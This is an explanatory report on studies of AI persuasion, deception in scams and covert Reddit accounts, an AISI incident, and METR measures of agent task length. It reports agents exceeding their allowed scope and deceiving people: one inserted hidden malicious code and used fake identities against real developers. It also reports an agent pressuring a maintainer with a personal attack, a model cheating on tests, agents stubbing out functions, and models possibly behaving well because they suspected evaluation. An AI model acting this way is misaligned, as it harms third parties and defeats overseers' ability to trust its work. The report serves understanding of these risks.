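Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could use small open models to build highly persuasive systems that lack the safeguards on commercial ones. That is plausible, but their own small model relied on a specially trained GPT-4o to score every candidate reply, and on training data from tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants. Someone working alone would need an open model to score replies and another source of data, and the experiments don't show how well a system built that way would work.

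### Instructions to use facts

Each model received one of eight prompts. The basic prompt contained only an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Others described techniques from research on human persuasion, such as storytelling, moral reframing (tying the policy to the listener's values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's views at length before arguing).

The information prompt, which asked for plenty of facts and evidence, worked best. Its effect was 10.6 points, 27% more than the basic prompt's 8.3. The next best prompt added 1.4 points. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic prompt, though this may reflect how models carry out the techniques more than the techniques themselves. A canvasser can spend the first five minutes on a doorstep listening and still have plenty of time left, but a seven-turn chat is too short for that.

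The success of the information prompt fits the link between claim density and persuasion in the contests with expert humans. But claim density explains little of the reward model's gain. Across prompts, each extra claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion. With the reward model, the open models made only 1.15 more claims per conversation, which should have added about a third of a point, but the gain was 2.3 points. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, perhaps better-chosen facts or clearer wording.

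Later models also respond differently to the same prompt. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reused the information prompt word for word in two experiments with 19,145 participants. It measured the percentage of people who ended up on the side the chatbot had argued for, so its figures are not comparable with the effects above. In the first experiment, the prompt lowered GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4's effect went from 18.5 to 19.2 points, a difference well within the margin of error. For all four models combined, the prompt made no clear difference.

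Newer models may already argue with facts when told only to persuade, which would leave the prompt little to add. This would not explain why GPT-4.1 got worse, especially since two earlier OpenAI models had gained the most from the prompt in the levers experiments. Chen and colleagues also used only two issues, the minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants, compared with 707 in the earlier work. The safest reading is that facts are a good default for a persuader, but that finding out what works for a particular model requires testing it.

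### Personalisation

Many people have worried that AI will persuade by tailoring its arguments to each person's age, politics or personality. The best-known evidence came from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received personal information about the participant.

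GPT-4 with personal information raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.2% compared with a human opponent. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an even contest has odds of 1. Raising those odds by 81.2% gives 1.812, which is a probability of 1.812 / 2.812, or 64.4%. This is the source of the widely quoted result that personalised GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time, excluding ties.

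This comparison mixes the effect of being GPT-4 with the effect of having the information. Isolating the effect of personalisation requires comparing GPT-4 with the information to GPT-4 without it. The original article reported that this difference was statistically significant (P = 0.04). Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction*, published in September 2026, fixed a calculation error and revised the P value to 0.07. The corrected estimate is a 48.7% increase in the odds, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6%.

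The study is compatible with a very large benefit from personalisation and also with none. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a benefit of 0.4 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 0.6. They tried giving the model the participant's initial rating and reasons, fine-tuning it on personalised conversations, and letting the reward model see nine further details such as age, education and party. None of these methods added as much as one point. The two studies may not conflict, since the first was too small to detect an effect of this size.

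Studies that report larger gains from personalization often use a comparison that favors it. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz and colleagues, 2024) found that people rated AI-written political messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their ideology. They were also willing to give slightly more money to the politician, about $2 more out of $100 for each standard deviation of liberalism. But the study compared matched messages with messages written for the other side. A conservative may dislike a message aimed at liberals and still find a generic message just as good as one aimed at conservatives. People may also rate a message as persuasive without being persuaded by it. Argyle and colleagues compared tailored messages with a generic one and found no clear advantage for tailoring.

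Tailoring arguments to each person can help only if different people respond to different ones, and in politics much the same arguments may work on most people. Some tailoring also happens in the conversation itself. A woman who opposes a new railway will usually mention in her first message whether she is worried about the cost or the countryside, and the model can address that concern without information about her age.

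These results don't rule out better methods of tailoring. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found no benefit from demographic tailoring, but wrote in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* that this result might be a lower bound because they had tested one model with one prompt. The experiments also did not test a chatbot that has talked to someone every day for a year, which would know far more about that person than nine facts from a questionnaire.

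### Why accuracy fell

Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made to people, from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100. They counted scores above 50 as accurate, and 81% of the claims met that threshold. But most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

With the information prompt, 62% of the claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. The same prompt lowered GPT-4.5's accuracy from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older version but 12.5 percentage points less accurate. The reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points, while supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points without making the models noticeably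 more persuasive.

The researchers also looked at the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive, based on the combination of AI model, prompt and training. These had an effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Among people who had initially disagreed, the effect was 26.5 points. These conversations contained an average of 22.1 claims, of which 29.7%, or six or seven per conversation, were inaccurate. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16.0%, or about one, were inaccurate.

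The experiments don't support the conclusion that false claims persuade better than true ones. Across the conditions, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. They also told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to make information up, and it became no more persuasive. This test is weak, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

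The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that helped to run the study, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* (2025) that a model that needs more and more facts may run out of reliable ones. Someone defending a higher pension age can probably give five solid figures from memory, but the twentieth is likely to be half-remembered. A language model will state the twentieth just as fluently as the first. On this account, inaccuracy is a by-product of asking for many facts, not the result of an attempt to deceive. A developer might reduce it by giving the model a search tool or rewarding accuracy alongside persuasion.

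Some of the apparent fall in accuracy could come from the automated checker. A true but obscure statistic is hard to confirm by web search, and a model that gives 25 facts will include more of these. The checker's ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84), but the comparison covered only 198 messages, all written by the older GPT-4o.

### Arguing for something false

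In the levers experiments, the models made false claims in support of political opinions, which are not themselves true or false. Other researchers have told models to argue for conclusions that are plainly wrong.

*When Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders who earned money for succeeding. Participants took a quiz that rewarded correct answers while one of these persuaders pushed them towards a right or wrong answer. Claude was more persuasive in both cases, so people who talked to it got more answers right when it argued for the right answer and fewer when it argued for a wrong one.

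Claude's advantage shrank as participants dealt with it repeatedly, while the human persuaders kept their influence. Perhaps people learn to recognise a chatbot's style and discount it. The researchers suggest that the models were persuasive partly because they wrote with more conviction than the humans did. If a writer sounds equally sure of right and wrong answers, conviction is a poor guide to truth, and readers who notice have good reason to stop trusting it.

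Conspiracy theories are a harder test because people have often believed them for years. Earlier work had shown that a conversation with GPT-4 can weaken such beliefs. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that the most capable models can also strengthen such beliefs when told to mislead. On average, arguing against a conspiracy theory had no inherent advantage over arguing for it. This counts against the idea that AI changed believers' minds in the earlier work mainly because it was arguing for the truth.

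However, debunking had two advantages that the averages do not show. It produced very large changes of belief more often, and it reduced people's intention to share the theory even when it had not reduced their belief. The paper suggests that debunking bots might therefore do better than bots that promote conspiracy theories if the two competed for the same audience. This prediction is based on separate conversations, and it depends on who chooses to talk to which bot, since someone who enjoys a conspiracy theory may never talk to one that argues against it.

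### Voters in three countries

Opinions about a candidate should be harder to change than opinions about an obscure policy, because voters have usually already heard a lot about the candidate. *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested this around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish national elections. Each participant talked with an AI model randomly assigned to argue for one of the two leading candidates. In the American experiment, more than 2,300 participants exchanged three rounds of messages with the model.

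The chatbot conversations shifted people's candidate preferences more than video advertisements typically do. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, the conversations worked best on people who had initially opposed the candidate, and fact-based arguments were more effective than talk about the candidate's personality. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that about a third of the shift remained when the researchers followed up with participants weeks later.

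That is close to the result of the levers experiments, in which 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In the later contests with expert humans, only about 15% of AI's effect remained after five to ten months. These figures can't be plotted as a single curve because the models and topics differ, but they all suggest that the effect fades steadily and that enough remains after a few weeks to matter on polling day.

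Lin and colleagues instructed their models to be truthful, but the models still made false claims, more on behalf of some candidates than others. In their commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), Vargiu and Nai attribute this to imbalances in the models' knowledge. If they are right, rival campaigns could give the same chatbot the same instruction to be truthful and still mislead voters to different degrees.

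Lin and colleagues took the effects of advertisements from earlier experiments with different participants and settings, so their comparison with chatbots needs some care. Chen and colleagues compared the two directly on one issue, the immigration policy. A 30- to 60-second campaign video raised support for it by 13.5 percentage points, and the four chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3. An earlier study in a similar setting, using the older Claude 3.5, found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion, so the models seem to have improved. But the chatbots also had several minutes to make their case, and the typical participant typed 68 words and the chatbot 614.

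Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). The effect occurred despite this warning, which ought to put people on their guard. However, as in the contests with experts, everyone had agreed in advance to take part.

### Petitions and purchases

All of these studies measure what people think, but campaigns usually aim to change what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both. Participants who had a conversation about a real petition, on subjects such as democratic reform and nuclear disarmament, were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign it than those who had chatted about a neutral topic. Their attitudes towards the petition also shifted by 0.15 standard deviations.

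The chatbot's effects on attitudes and on signatures were uncorrelated, both across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in one experiment and across eight persuasion strategies in another. Correlations across so few averages are imprecise, and if the versions differed little in true strength, random noise would hide any link between the two effects. Still, the result makes sense. Someone fully convinced about nuclear disarmament may not bother to sign, and someone mildly sympathetic may sign because the chatbot asked directly and made it easy.

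Most of the levers experiments' findings, including the value of facts, concern attitudes and may not carry over to action. Signing a petition is also about the easiest political act, so signatures may not predict votes either.

Shopping experiments give a more direct measure of persuasion because participants keep the product they choose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants browsed a real catalogue of e-books and picked one. Some used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books higher. Others used a chatbot that listed sponsored books first, or one instructed to persuade them to choose a sponsored book. The researchers recorded whether participants chose a sponsored book, whether they preferred the book to a dollar, and whether they noticed any bias.

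The chatbot's persuasion changed which books people chose, but did not detectably reduce how much they valued their choice. That is reassuring if the sponsored books suited people equally well. But customers might then have no reason to complain about being steered, so a company could not rely on complaints to reveal it. The stakes were also low, since the e-books were worth about a dollar and few people care much which of two novels they get. People choosing a pension or a medical treatment have far more to lose from bad advice, so they have more reason to check it.

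## Covert accounts, phishing and trust-building scams

Everyone in the experiments described so far had agreed to take part in research, even if they weren't told whether a person or a machine was writing to them. Scams and covert campaigns target people without their consent. If an AI outperforms people in these settings, it may be because it argues better, can keep writing without a break, or will pretend to be anyone. The cause matters for defence, because a ban on false identities would do little against an AI that succeeds through good argument.

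### The Reddit experiment

Users of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to any comment that makes them reconsider, even in part. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on the forum without telling its members or moderators.

The results appear only in a preliminary extended abstract of a few pages, *Can AI Change Your View?*, which is the source of every figure below on how often the accounts succeeded. The researchers decided not to publish a full paper after the experiment became public, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, and the university has not disclosed their names.

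The accounts replied to 1,061 posts, and software randomly chose one of three kinds of reply for each. For a generic reply, the models received only the post. For a personalised reply, they also received another model's guesses, based on the author's earlier posts, about the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The third kind came from a model fine-tuned on comments that had won deltas. Each time, the system drafted 16 replies and a model picked the best, much as the reward model did in the levers experiments. A researcher checked each reply for harmful content.

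| Source of comments | Share earning a delta (95% interval) | Percentile among all users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18% (13 to 25) | 99th | 98th |
| AI, generic | 17% (12 to 23) | 98th | 96th |
| AI, trained on successful comments | 9% (5 to 14) | 88th | 75th |
| Human commenters | 3% (2 to 3) | | |

The percentiles include only regular users, meaning people who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year. Experts were regular users who had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year began. The widely quoted "98th percentile" is the rank of the personalised replies among experts, or of the generic replies among all regular users.

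As in the levers experiments, personal information made almost no difference, and training a model to imitate successful arguments did not help. On Reddit, the model trained this way earned deltas about half as often as the others.

### How good is the 98th percentile?

The human average is easy to beat because it includes every direct reply to a post, even those written in haste, whereas each AI comment was the best of 16 drafts. The comparison with experts is more demanding, but experts also sometimes write casually, and they weren't being paid to win.

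The researchers discarded every post that later disappeared from the forum, which removed 55% of the sample and left 478 of 1,061 posts. This could seriously bias the results, because people may be more likely to delete a post when the discussion has gone badly. If the three groups were about equal in size, the AI comments earned about 70 deltas on the remaining posts. If the discarded posts had all yielded none, the overall rate would have been 70/1,061, or 6.6%. This is less than half the reported rate but still more than twice the human average, so deletions alone probably can't explain the AI's lead.

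Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded* adds that the study did not control for bots, trolls or the forum's reward system. Bots could affect both sides of the comparison, since some "human" comments may have come from other people's AI accounts. The forum's reward, a delta, is a public acknowledgement of a good point, and users who come to have their views challenged may award one generously. The researchers did not measure attitudes before and after, and could not tell whether anyone still held the new view a week later.

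Linch notes that GPT-4o ranked lower than the Zurich system in a test by OpenAI, which had the model write arguments like those on r/ChangeMyView and paid people to rate them. The ratings put it at about the 78th percentile of human writers. The Zurich system differed in several ways that could explain the gap. For example, it chose among 16 drafts, used more than one model and made false claims about who was writing.

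### Invented lives

The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) describes a public post in which the forum's moderators listed these identities. According to the abstract, no user suggested that an AI had written the comments.

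The moderators later released the comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of them in *How Far Did They Go?*. Of these, 43% claimed a social, professional or personal identity and 65% appealed to personal experience. A language model has no personal experience, so first-person claims to it were false. About 75% of the comments also cited outside sources such as laws or studies, and 93% openly disagreed with or corrected the other person. According to earlier research, most comments by people on the same forum make no claim to authority.

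These percentages are approximate because a language model did the coding, though the researchers checked samples of its work. They did not compare the AI comments with human ones from the same discussions. Jaidka and Ahmed report that the researchers told at least some of the accounts to disregard ethical considerations, so the lies show what the models would do with that permission but are weak evidence of what they would do without it.

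It is uncertain how much the lying helped. An invented trauma counsellor has an advantage in an argument about trauma, because contradicting her feels rude and readers can't check her credentials. But in many of the comments, the writer claimed no particular identity, and a well-researched reply of more than 200 words might have earned a delta without one. A better experiment would give false identities to a random subset of replies. The Zurich team randomised the use of personal information about the reader, which made little difference, but did not randomise the use of false identities.

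Linch considers how easily the accounts lied more informative than their exact rank, and argues that the study's unfairness makes it more realistic, since anyone using AI to manipulate people will be unfair too. That is a good reason to take the experiment seriously as a demonstration, but it doesn't make 18% a reliable estimate.

### The objections of the people involved

The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments and apologised. They argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. The moderators replied that they often help researchers who ask first, and that these researchers had manipulated members, whereas others had only observed them. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study "one of the worst violations of research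 ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried that members would no longer trust that they were arguing with people, since a forum like this depends on that trust.

According to Pursuit, the university's ethics board approved arguments based on values, but the researchers switched to personalised ones without seeking new approval. An expert interviewed for Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) compared the forum to a school, where a researcher would ask the administration before starting. The expert also thought the study probably could not be treated as low-risk because it involved posing as a trauma therapist.

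The university formally warned the lead researcher but at first defended the project, saying it yielded important insights at minimal risk. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the university later said that its ethics committee's assessments were recommendations without legal force, and promised stricter reviews and consultation with online communities. As a result, nobody is likely to repeat the experiment openly, so its figures may remain unconfirmed and unrefuted.

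### Phishing and a week of friendship

Phishing messages trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. An early study, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), found that AI phishing emails did about as well as those written by human experts. It divided 101 participants into four groups and sent each group a different kind of email. The click rate was 12% for ordinary phishing emails, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails, and 56% for AI emails that a person had corrected.

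With about 25 people in each group, the figures near 54% could each be off by roughly 20 percentage points, so either the experts or the AI might really have been well ahead. The difference between these emails and the ordinary ones is too large to be chance. Even if the AI only matches the experts, it saves an attacker labour, because no expert has to research and write each email.

A romance scam depends on weeks of conversation. The scammer contacts strangers, befriends or courts the promising ones, and eventually steers them into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked inside such operations, many of them trafficking victims whom the gangs had forced to take part. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff worked only on making contact and building trust, mostly from scripts.

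Gressel and colleagues then tested whether AI could do the trust-building. They told participants the study was about how people form relationships online, and asked them to text two partners for at least 15 minutes each per day for seven days. One partner was a person and the other was an AI agent that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and was instructed to deny being an AI. Conversations stayed platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

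Of the 32 people who started the main study, 22 finished. The AI got 46% of them (about ten people) to comply, and the human partners got 18% (about four). Participants also reported more trust in the AI overall (p = 0.007). The AI scored clearly higher on emotional trust, but the difference in how reliable the partners seemed could have been due to chance.

Two features of the study make the compliance result less certain. Because the same people received both requests, a difference of six people is statistically significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test only if everyone who complied with the human partner also complied with the AI. The human partners also recommended a puzzle app, while the AI recommended a productivity app, and some participants may have had more use for the productivity app.

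The human baseline is also weak. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, who did the texting as part of their normal work. They lacked the months of practice that real scammers have and faced no threats over missed quotas. Gressel and colleagues regard the staff's performance as a low estimate of what a criminal gang could achieve. The result shows that AI can beat briefly trained amateurs at gaining trust, but not how it would compare with professionals.

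The trial helps separate the effect of lying from other advantages, because the human partners also played invented characters and followed the same general plan. The AI also lied about being human, but that only put it level with partners who were. The AI's attentiveness is a more likely explanation for its lead. Participants sent between 70% and 80% of their messages to the AI, and one described it as a very good listener who was interested in everything he said. It could restart a conversation after a long silence and, unlike a person with a job, always had time to reply attentively.

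The AI's mistakes did little damage. It once forgot a participant's name and another time introduced itself twice, but people accepted its excuses about being forgetful. When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. Participants may also have missed signs that were there all week because they had no reason to look for them. If so, a simple warning could help a good deal.

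Automatic filters are unlikely to provide that warning. Three widely used moderation tools identified none of 250 simulated romance-scam conversations, because each early message is friendly and harmless when read alone.

Criminals have so far used AI as an assistant. All 34 insiders interviewed about AI from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, polish and draft replies. None of the interviews revealed an operation that had automated the whole scam. Insiders said that trafficked labour was still cheaper than model access, and that gangs kept the final step, getting the money, for their most skilled people. AI's advantage in volume therefore depends on the price of model access, which has been falling.

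### The pressured maintainer

Researchers set up the deception in the Reddit experiment and the romance trial, but in July 2026 an AI agent began a deception that nobody had asked for. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing seven models on a cybersecurity exercise that involved breaking into a simulated computer network. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, states that in 10 of 122 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

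In the most serious run, Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that two software developers were part of the exercise. It proposed a change containing hidden malicious code to one of their public projects, and used a false human identity to write to the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. When someone objected, it created a second false identity to vouch for the first.

AISI stresses that it never instructed the agent to deceive, and the agent chose deception itself as a way to complete the task. But AISI had told it to break into a network, given it open internet access and switched off the developer's filters against cyber misuse, and hadn't forbidden it to trick people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also ruled out the intended solution, although the agent misbehaved in other runs where the instructions were correct. Because the task was already about attack, the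 deception is weak evidence of what an agent would do in an ordinary task such as booking a holiday.

The attempt failed because the person who objected and the maintainer were both careful. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* identifies the objector as Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student in Texas with no part in the test. He noticed the malicious code and warned the maintainer. The agent altered the code, claimed the original had been an accident and kept arguing. Demir did not realise he was dealing with an AI, and he began to doubt his own judgement when the second account took the agent's side. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help examine it, and confirmed that he had been right. The maintainer refused the change.

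Demir's doubt suggests that the false identities had some effect. A test in an isolated environment protected him because its result did not depend on what anyone said. The users of r/ChangeMyView had no similar way to check whether a stranger's life story was true.

The campaign was poor at persuasion. The agent failed to convince the one person whose approval it needed, and it chose the wrong target, so even an accepted change would not have got it into the simulated network. Its strength was persistence. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), which summarises two reviews that AISI and Anthropic published on 23 October, reports that the agent was still pressing the maintainers when it used up its text allowance for the run.

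Persistence can make up for a lack of skill when failed attempts have few consequences. If only one maintainer in fifty would give in, an attacker who pressed a hundred of them independently would have an 87% chance of at least one success. AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

In its review, Anthropic replayed the run many times from different points, without real internet access, to see how readily the model would do the same again. From early points, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays. When Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to note that real people might be harmed, the figure fell to 13%. Once the attack was under way, similar information had little effect. The model stopped on its own in 2% of replays, and in 5% when the transcript made it clear that the developers were real. Another model simulated the outside world's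 responses, so these rates may not match those under the original conditions.

The agent's beliefs are hard to establish. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that during the original run the agent wrote that GitHub, the site hosting the project, was probably real, but still treated the developers as part of the exercise. AISI found that the agent's mistaken justifications always favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated. Honest confusion should produce errors in both directions, so AISI suggests that the pattern could be motivated reasoning, but says it can't confirm this without more information about the model's training.

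Anthropic (2026) describes a related case that happened outside any test. A maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected a change proposed by an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to press him into reversing his decision. It, too, responded to an ordinary refusal with pressure, which suggests that volunteers who review code will need to get used to such behavior.

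Newer Anthropic models began the GitHub attack in 0% to 13% of replays. This may reflect better training, but AISI observed that the newer models also mentioned more often that they might be under evaluation. The replays can't rule out that these models behaved well because they suspected a test, and would behave differently towards a real maintainer.

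## Long software projects and professional tasks

Agents have only recently been able to keep working on a problem until their allowance runs out, as the one on GitHub did. In early 2023, the best language model finished only about half of the software tasks that take a programmer four minutes. Three years later, the best models finished about half of those that take a programmer more than a working day. These figures, from METR, are the most widely quoted evidence that AI can execute long plans.

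### From minutes to hours

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives most of METR's series of 50% time horizons in round numbers.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
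| Claude Mythos Preview | METR added it in May 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The horizon grew 180-fold in the 35 months from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, doubling every four or five months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found a doubling about every seven months since 2019 but suggested that the pace had picked up in 2024. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024.

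The time horizons in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* are based on tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR usually measures a task's length by paying professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do it as fast as they can, and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours, so a slow time counts for less than in an ordinary average. The model attempts every task six times, about 1,000 runs in all. Reviewers check any suspicious successes before METR fits the curve.

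METR's human times leave out people who failed, which probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, since slow workers are more likely to give up. But METR thinks its times are too long overall, because the contractors start each task without prior context. It suggests treating a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire two hours.

Horizons are much shorter at 80% reliability. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's 50% horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon as 27 minutes. These values make k about 0.58 in the formula from the first section, which gives a shallow curve and a success rate of about 71% on one-hour tasks.

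The failures are also concentrated in certain tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its time horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running the model again therefore fixes only some of the failures, and a user who can't tell in advance which tasks it will fail has to check everything.

### Why the newest values are unreliable

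METR warns that its tasks can't measure horizons above 16 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and a model has to fail many tasks before its limit can be estimated. The uncertainty was already large for Claude Opus 4.6, whose interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. The horizon's doubling time after GPT-5 was about eight months if the true value was 5 hours, or six weeks if it was 66.

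When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40. Counting cheating as success gives more than 270 hours. Excluding the runs with cheating gives 71 hours, but the interval widens to between 13 and 11,400 hours because few runs of the longest tasks remain. METR considers none of these figures robust. The lowest isn't necessarily the most accurate, since a model that cheats on a task may also be able to do it honestly. METR judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead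 of its rivals.

Since then METR has also relied on other kinds of evidence. In September it tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a low-budget version of a contest to train a small language model quickly (METR, 2026). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

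Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people. The sampling problem affects the level of the time horizons more than the trend. If all the human times were double what they should be, every horizon would halve, but the doubling time would stay the same. The complaint about the tasks is more serious, because METR itself found that agents do substantially worse when their work is judged as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

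Figures from real work are consistent with this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 agents working alone completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. That implies a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours, well below METR's figure for the best models. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from company data like these that METR's curve badly overstates what AI can do on the job. He is probably right about the current level of ability, but OpenAI's success rate on the four-to-eight-hour tasks was only 13% in March, so agents are also improving quickly at messy work.

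### Porting Bun

One large project gives a better idea of what agents contribute than an average over many small ones. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, and has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers free memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so kept causing leaks and crashes. The language Rust prevents many of these mistakes automatically, but Sumner thought that translating Bun's 535,496 lines of code would take a small team a year, during which the team could not improve Bun.

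*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner rewrote Bun with an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in May 2026. Eleven days after he started, the new version passed Bun's entire test suite and he merged it into the main code. Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025 and employs Sumner, so he is not a neutral source, but his account is detailed and includes what went wrong.

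Sumner made the decisions that shaped the project. He chose to translate everything at once and as literally as possible, so that his team would still recognise the code. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, which produced a written guide for the agents. He tried the method on three files before translating all 1,448. He also decided that one agent would write the code, two others would look only for faults in it, and a fourth would fix them.

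Agents did nearly all of the work that followed, in about 50 of these automated workflows. Up to 64 agents ran at a time, and at their fastest they wrote 1,300 lines of code a minute. None of the code worked at first. The agents then fixed about 16,000 compilation errors, and after the first full test run they cut the number of failing test files from 972 to 23 in two days.

The agents also made mistakes that Sumner had to catch. Early on, agents sharing the same copy of the code kept undoing one another's changes, so he banned the commands responsible. Later he asked for code that would compile, and some agents replaced the difficult functions with empty ones, which compile but do nothing. He then added a rule for the reviewing agents. Much like the manager of a large team, he generally corrected the instructions and left the agents to correct the code.

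The port introduced 19 known faults, all since repaired. One occurred because an agent had set a storage limit to a placeholder value, with a note that a later phase would supply the right one, but nobody replaced it. The limit fell from 8.4 million file names to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded it. The new version also fixes 128 bugs that were present in the old one.

The computing would have cost around $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, which would cost $300,000 even at a modest $100,000 each. Nobody tested this estimate, and he says the realistic alternative was never doing the work at all. Willison (2026) found some outside evidence that the result is in use. His installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which runs on Bun, contained the names of 563 Rust files.

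Few projects offer such good conditions. The old program specified exactly what the new one should do. The tests made more than a million separate checks, and because they were written in a third language, they worked unchanged on the Rust version. An agent could find out within minutes whether a repair had worked. Although the plan was largely Sumner's, the port is strong evidence that agents can carry out an enormous plan when success is this easy to check.

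### Two tests of paid work

Most paid work isn't programming and doesn't come with large sets of automatic checks. Two benchmarks compare AI's output with that of paid professionals across a wide range of this work, and their results seem to conflict.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests AI models on tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience created the tasks from their own work. A typical task is to turn a set of reference files into a spreadsheet, a slide deck or some social media posts, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*. Other experts compare the AI's version with the professional's without knowing which is which. In the updated results, the best model won or tied about 74% of these comparisons.

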